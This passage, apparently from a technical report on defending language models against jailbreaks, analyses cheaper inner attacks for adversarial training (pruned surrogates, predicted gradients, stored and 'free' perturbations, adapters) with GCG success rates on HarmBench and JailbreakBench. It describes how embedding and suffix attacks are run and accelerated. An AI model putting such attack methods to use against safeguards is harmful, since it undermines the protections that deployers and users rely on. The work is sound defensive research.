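Xhonneux and colleagues found that GCG succeeded less often after one-step CAPO. This is some evidence against the worst possibility, that the model learned only to recognise single-step perturbations. It doesn't show how the model behaves inside the training ball, where catastrophic overfitting would appear.

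To test whether a weak inner attack left the one-step model vulnerable, a developer would attack it and a ten-step model at the same radius, with many more steps than either used in training. If the one-step model resisted single-step attacks but failed against the longer attack, and the ten-step model withstood both, the weak inner attack would be the cause. If both models withstood every embedding attack but still failed against attacks in real text, adding attack steps during training would be the wrong fix.

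This test needs little compute. Running 100 steps from 10 random starts on 40 requests takes 80,000 forward and backward passes per model, less than a third of what a full GCG attack uses on a single request.

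## Making each attack step cheaper

A developer can keep all ten attack steps and save compute by doing less work in each one. The attack can run on a smaller copy of the model, skip the backward pass, or reuse perturbations and gradients from earlier in training. These shortcuts can also weaken the attack.

### Attacking a pruned copy of the model

He et al. run the inner attack on a surrogate, a copy of the model with some neurons removed, then apply the finished perturbation to the full model for the weight update. They remove neurons only from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

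To decide which neurons to keep, they score each one on a small set of unattacked training examples:

$$s_{l,j}=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\left|\,a^{(l)}_{t,j}(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a^{(l)}_{t,j}}\right|$$

Here $a^{(l)}_{t,j}$ is the activation (output) of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ at token $t$, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss $\ell$ changes with it. Their product approximates how much the loss would change if the neuron were set to zero, so the score estimates the neuron's importance. A neuron with activation 2 and derivative 0.1 contributes 0.2, and one with activation 0.1 and derivative 1 contributes 0.1. The method ranks the neurons of all layers together and removes the lowest-ranked ones.

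The table shows GCG's success rate on film reviews against full Pythia-1.4B classifiers trained with different surrogates. The rate was 97 percent against the model with no defence.

| Feed-forward neurons removed | Chosen by | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 26% |
| 25% | Importance score | 33% |
| 25% | Chance | 95% |
| 25% | Difference in activation between the two classes | 97% |
| 50% | Importance score | 89% |
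| 75% | Importance score | 95% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons at random made the training almost useless, although the model still classified unaltered reviews well. The perturbations from a badly pruned copy evidently had little effect on the full model, so it learned little from them.

The rise from 26 to 33 percent could be due to chance, because the test used only 100 reviews. On spam detection, removing a quarter of the neurons lowered GCG's success rate from 26 to 8 percent, too large a change to be explained by the choice of test emails. He et al. suggest that pruning may have removed noisy neurons and left a cleaner attack direction. Removing half of the neurons raised the rate to 76 percent. The effect of light pruning is therefore uncertain, while heavy pruning clearly ruins the attack.

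They also prove that the combined activation-times-gradient of the removed neurons limits how much attack strength is lost through pruning. The proof assumes that no removed neuron has an activation close to zero. Without that assumption, a neuron with a tiny activation and a large derivative would get a low score even though the attack gradient flows through it.

They report that removing a quarter of the feed-forward neurons cuts training compute to 0.804 of the unpruned figure, a saving of almost 20 percent, but their own FLOP formulas give a factor of about 0.85. Those neurons hold about a sixth of all parameters, so removing them could not save more than 17 percent even if the attack were the only computation.

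The full method combines the surrogate with representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model and trains a small correction to the hidden vectors of one layer. It uses an average of 29.6 percent less compute over three models than LAT that trains all the weights. The values in the column without pruning come from applying the paper's formulas to its listed settings.

| Model | Compute saved against LAT | Saving without pruning | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, combined method |
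|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

Most of the saving comes from shorter backward passes. The weight update needs gradients only back to the layer with the correction, and on Qwen the attack also starts ten layers later than in LAT, so its gradients pass through fewer layers. For Llama, the published figure matches the formula without pruning, so it may omit a saving that the surrogate provided.

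The switch to ReFT and pruning both reduced robustness. On Pythia, the switch raised GCG's success rate from 14 to 26 percent, and pruning raised it further to 33 percent. Attacks with random suffixes also succeeded more often, with the largest increase on Qwen, from 6 to 38 percent. The measured time per update fell by 32 percent on Pythia but only 13 percent on Qwen, because some work, such as moving data in memory, does not shrink with the number of operations.

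The surrogate suits ReFT because the base model never changes, so one set of importance scores can be used for the whole run. CAT trains adapters throughout the model, so the scores could become outdated. The possible compute saving is also small. If each surrogate pass takes five-sixths of the compute of a full pass, running ten attack steps on the surrogate would reduce total compute by 9 percent for CAT and 14 percent for CAPO.

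### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek and colleagues replace the backward pass with a linear formula. They run the model only as far as an intermediate layer, take each token's hidden vector $h$ there, and estimate the direction of the attack gradient as

$$\hat g = A\,h+b .$$

They fit the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ by regression on exact gradients, computed for sample prompts and attacked versions of them. They prove that such a formula is the best possible predictor for a certain idealised, infinitely wide network, but for a real model it is an approximation. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradients had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the exact ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

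The table compares predicted and exact gradients on HarmBench requests. Speed is the number of prompts attacked per second.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one exact step | 12.6% | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Success, one predicted step | 6.8% | 11.6% | 15.4% |
| Success, ten predicted steps | 3.9% | 18.7% | 15.4% |
| Speed, one exact step | 5.1 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Speed, one predicted step | 60.5 | 73.4 | 47.4 |
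| Speed, ten predicted steps | 6.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

A predicted step is 6 to 12 times as fast as an exact one. On Qwen3-4B, the number of successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, the paper's headline gain of 532 percent. That measure suits an attacker who can drop a failed request and try another. Training needs a strong perturbation for every prompt in the batch, and by that standard the predicted attack is weaker on all three models.

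More steps do not make up for this. With exact gradients, ten steps succeed far more often than one. With predicted gradients, going from one step to ten lowered the success rate on Qwen3, raised it modestly on Qwen2.5 and left it unchanged on Llama 2, probably because the errors compound from step to step. Ten predicted steps take about as long as one exact step and succeed less often, so one exact step is the better choice for a developer with that much time per prompt.

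The predictor must also be trained. Training one for Qwen2.5-3B took 159 to 260 seconds, and in a one-step attack the predictor saves that much time after 1,280 to 2,113 prompts. The training time matters little when the model stays fixed, but adversarial training changes the weights at every update, and Ciosek and colleagues note that the predictor may then need retraining. CAT attacks 6,240 prompts in a whole run, so at the same speeds, training the predictor three to five times would take as long as it saves over exact single steps.

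Ciosek and colleagues name adversarial training as a possible use of gradient prediction, but they tested the method only as an attack on fixed models. A model trained against an outdated predictor might learn to resist the predicted direction and stay vulnerable in others. The predictor may also fail on unfamiliar requests. On JailbreakBench, attacks using predicted gradients never succeeded against Qwen3 or Llama 2 at any number of steps, while attacks using exact gradients broke Llama 2 on 26 percent of requests with ten steps.

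They also used predicted gradients to propose GCG's token swaps. The attack ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast, and its success rates barely changed because it still tests every candidate on the real model. The speedup is larger than the number of passes would suggest, since the backward pass is only one of several hundred passes in a typical GCG step. Either that pass takes much longer than the others, or the two versions differ in other ways.

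### Keeping a perturbation between updates

An inner attack normally discards its perturbation after each weight update. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) keeps the perturbation for the whole run, although it does not train a defence against jailbreaks. Its method splits the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple components, so that only a few are needed to reproduce the model's output on any given text. The attacker fully or partly switches off components labelled unnecessary, choosing the combination that changes the output most. If the output changes a lot, the method has labelled some components wrongly.

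Finding that combination from scratch for every batch would take many steps, so Bushnaq and colleagues keep one set of switch settings across batches. They improve it three times per batch, or 1.2 million times over 400,000 batches. Two of the three improvements need separate passes. The third uses gradients from the pass that also updates the decomposition, much as free adversarial training does for images.

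Each weight update changes the loss surface, so a stored perturbation that was close to the worst case may no longer be. More gradient steps can usually correct this, but training makes that harder by lowering the loss exactly where the stored perturbation sits. If the surface there becomes flat or forms a minor peak, the attack gets stuck, and the training loss looks excellent even though stronger perturbations remain elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues warn of this and evaluate with fresh settings for every batch.

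| Steps in the fresh attack | Divergence from the original model's output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The decomposition roughly withstands 20 fresh steps and fails completely at 160. Extra freedom in the fresh attack does not explain the failure, because the fresh attack must use the same settings for every text in the batch, while the stored one has separate settings for each place in the batch. Proving that reuse caused the failure would still require a second decomposition trained on fresh attacks. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete resistance would be undesirable in their task, because an attacker with enough steps can exploit random noise in the model.

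Their scheme does not transfer directly to CAT. A switch setting applies to the same component for every prompt, but a shift in the fifth token's embedding has no meaning for a different prompt. A developer could instead store one perturbation per harmful request and resume the attack from it whenever that request recurs. CAT and CAPO each train on about 1,200 different requests. At 30 tokens per request and 4,096 numbers of 16 bits per token, the perturbations would take up about 300 megabytes in total.

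CAPO makes 20 passes through its requests, so two attack steps per pass would total 40 on each request, compared with ten in the fresh attack. The weights are updated about 18 times between visits to the same request. CAT makes at most five passes, with about 156 updates between visits, so its stored perturbations would be much staler. R2D2's pool of text attacks can also go stale. Resetting stored embedding perturbations regularly, as R2D2 does with its text attacks, and occasionally comparing them with a fresh attack would reduce this risk.

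### Free adversarial training for CAT

CAT already computes most of what the attack needs when it updates the weights. The away loss depends on the log-probability of the harmful answer, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_\delta L_{\text{away}} = c\;\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta),$$

where $c$ is positive because the loss rises with that probability. The gradient on the right is the one that CAT's attack follows. The attack uses only its sign, so the factor $c$ makes no difference. One backward pass for the harmful answer could therefore provide both the weight gradients and the next attack step.

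A free version of CAT would work like this:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests and set $\delta$ to zero or to small random values.
2. Run the model forward and backward on the perturbed requests, once with the safe answer and once with the harmful answer.
3. Update the weights, but keep the gradient with respect to $\delta$ from the harmful answer.
4. Move $\delta$ in the sign direction of that gradient and project it back into the ball.
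5. Repeat with the same requests for $m$ turns, then load new ones.

The ordinary conversations can change at every turn, because CAT does not attack them.

If the code adds the toward and away losses before a single backward pass, the gradient for $\delta$ combines both. Following it raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers that of the safe one. This attack differs from CAT's but is closer to the min-max formula. If the cut-off on the away loss makes its gradient zero, the attack gets no direction, and the code has to compute the gradient of the log-probability separately.

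Short training runs also limit $m$. With $m = 8$, which worked well for images, CAT's 780 updates would cover only about 60 percent of its requests. With $m = 5$, they would cover each request once, but the model would train on perturbations that had received only zero to four attack steps. At the step size listed for Mistral, four steps cover at most half of the listed radius, so each step would have to be longer to reach it. In vision, free training with steps as long as the radius collapsed at large radii.

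The table follows Xhonneux and colleagues' method for counting passes per weight update. In the surrogate row, each pass through the pruned copy counts as five-sixths of a full pass.

| Inner attack | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ten exact steps | 300 | 1,536 |
| Ten steps on a surrogate without a quarter of its feed-forward neurons | 273 | 1,323 |
| Stored perturbation, two extra steps per visit | 172 | 512 |
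| One exact step | 156 | 384 |
| Free training | 140 | 256 |

Free training would cut CAT's passes by more than half compared with ten attack steps, but by only 10 percent compared with one fresh step. It would also use an outdated gradient and repeat batches. CAPO would cut passes by a third compared with one fresh step, so it is the better candidate for an experiment.

No published work seems to test free adversarial training with embedding attacks on a decoder, which writes text one token at a time. The closest method for language is *FreeLB* (2019), which aims to improve performance on ordinary inputs. It perturbs the embeddings of models such as BERT that read a whole text, for instance to classify it. It takes several attack steps per batch, adds up the weight gradients from all of them, and then updates the weights once.

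*FreeLB* thus uses weight gradients that an ordinary attack would not compute or would throw away, but it still needs a forward and a backward pass for every step. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a logical reasoning competition. The entry's developers used *FreeLB* on a base-size model but dropped it for the large one because it multiplied the training time. A lighter penalty had given them exactly the same score on the base-size model.

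### Adapters and 4-bit weights

CAT's LoRA matrices, also called adapters, and its 4-bit weights make training possible on smaller hardware, but neither removes an attack pass.

Adapters save compute in the weight update because they avoid nearly all the weight gradients, which otherwise take about a third of the FLOPs in a forward and backward pass. The backward pass still has to propagate gradients through the frozen network to reach the adapters in the early layers.

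An attack step needs no weight gradients, so training adapters instead of all the weights doesn't change its compute. In the classifier version of CAT that He and colleagues used, with $N$ parameters and $L$ tokens, a ten-step attack takes $40NL$ FLOPs, and the weight update takes $8NL$ with adapters or $12NL$ when all weights are trained. Adapters lower the total by 8 percent and raise the attack's share from 77 to 83 percent.

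The larger benefit is lower memory use, because the optimiser keeps running averages only for the weights it trains, which were less than 1 percent of the model in those experiments. But adapters do not shrink the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. On Qwen-2.5-3B at 16-bit precision, CAT with adapters used up to 51 gigabytes, and LAT, which trained all the weights, used 56. The combined method with ReFT and a surrogate used 15.

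Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The usual software converts the weights back to higher precision before each multiplication, so the number of operations stays about the same and the conversion adds a little work. The freed memory can hold a larger batch, which may shorten the run. Rounding also makes the 4-bit model slightly different from the original. A developer who later combines the adapters with the full-precision weights will have trained against attacks computed on a close approximation of the final model.

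Making the trainable part very small can also weaken the protection. He et al. tested ReFT corrections of different ranks on Llama, where the rank is the number of directions in the hidden vectors that the correction can change. GCG succeeded in 94 percent of cases at rank 4, 87 percent at rank 16, 56 percent at rank 32 and 15 percent at rank 64. Even at rank 64, the correction had less than 0.01 percent as many parameters as the model, so using a lower rank lost most of the robustness and saved almost no compute.
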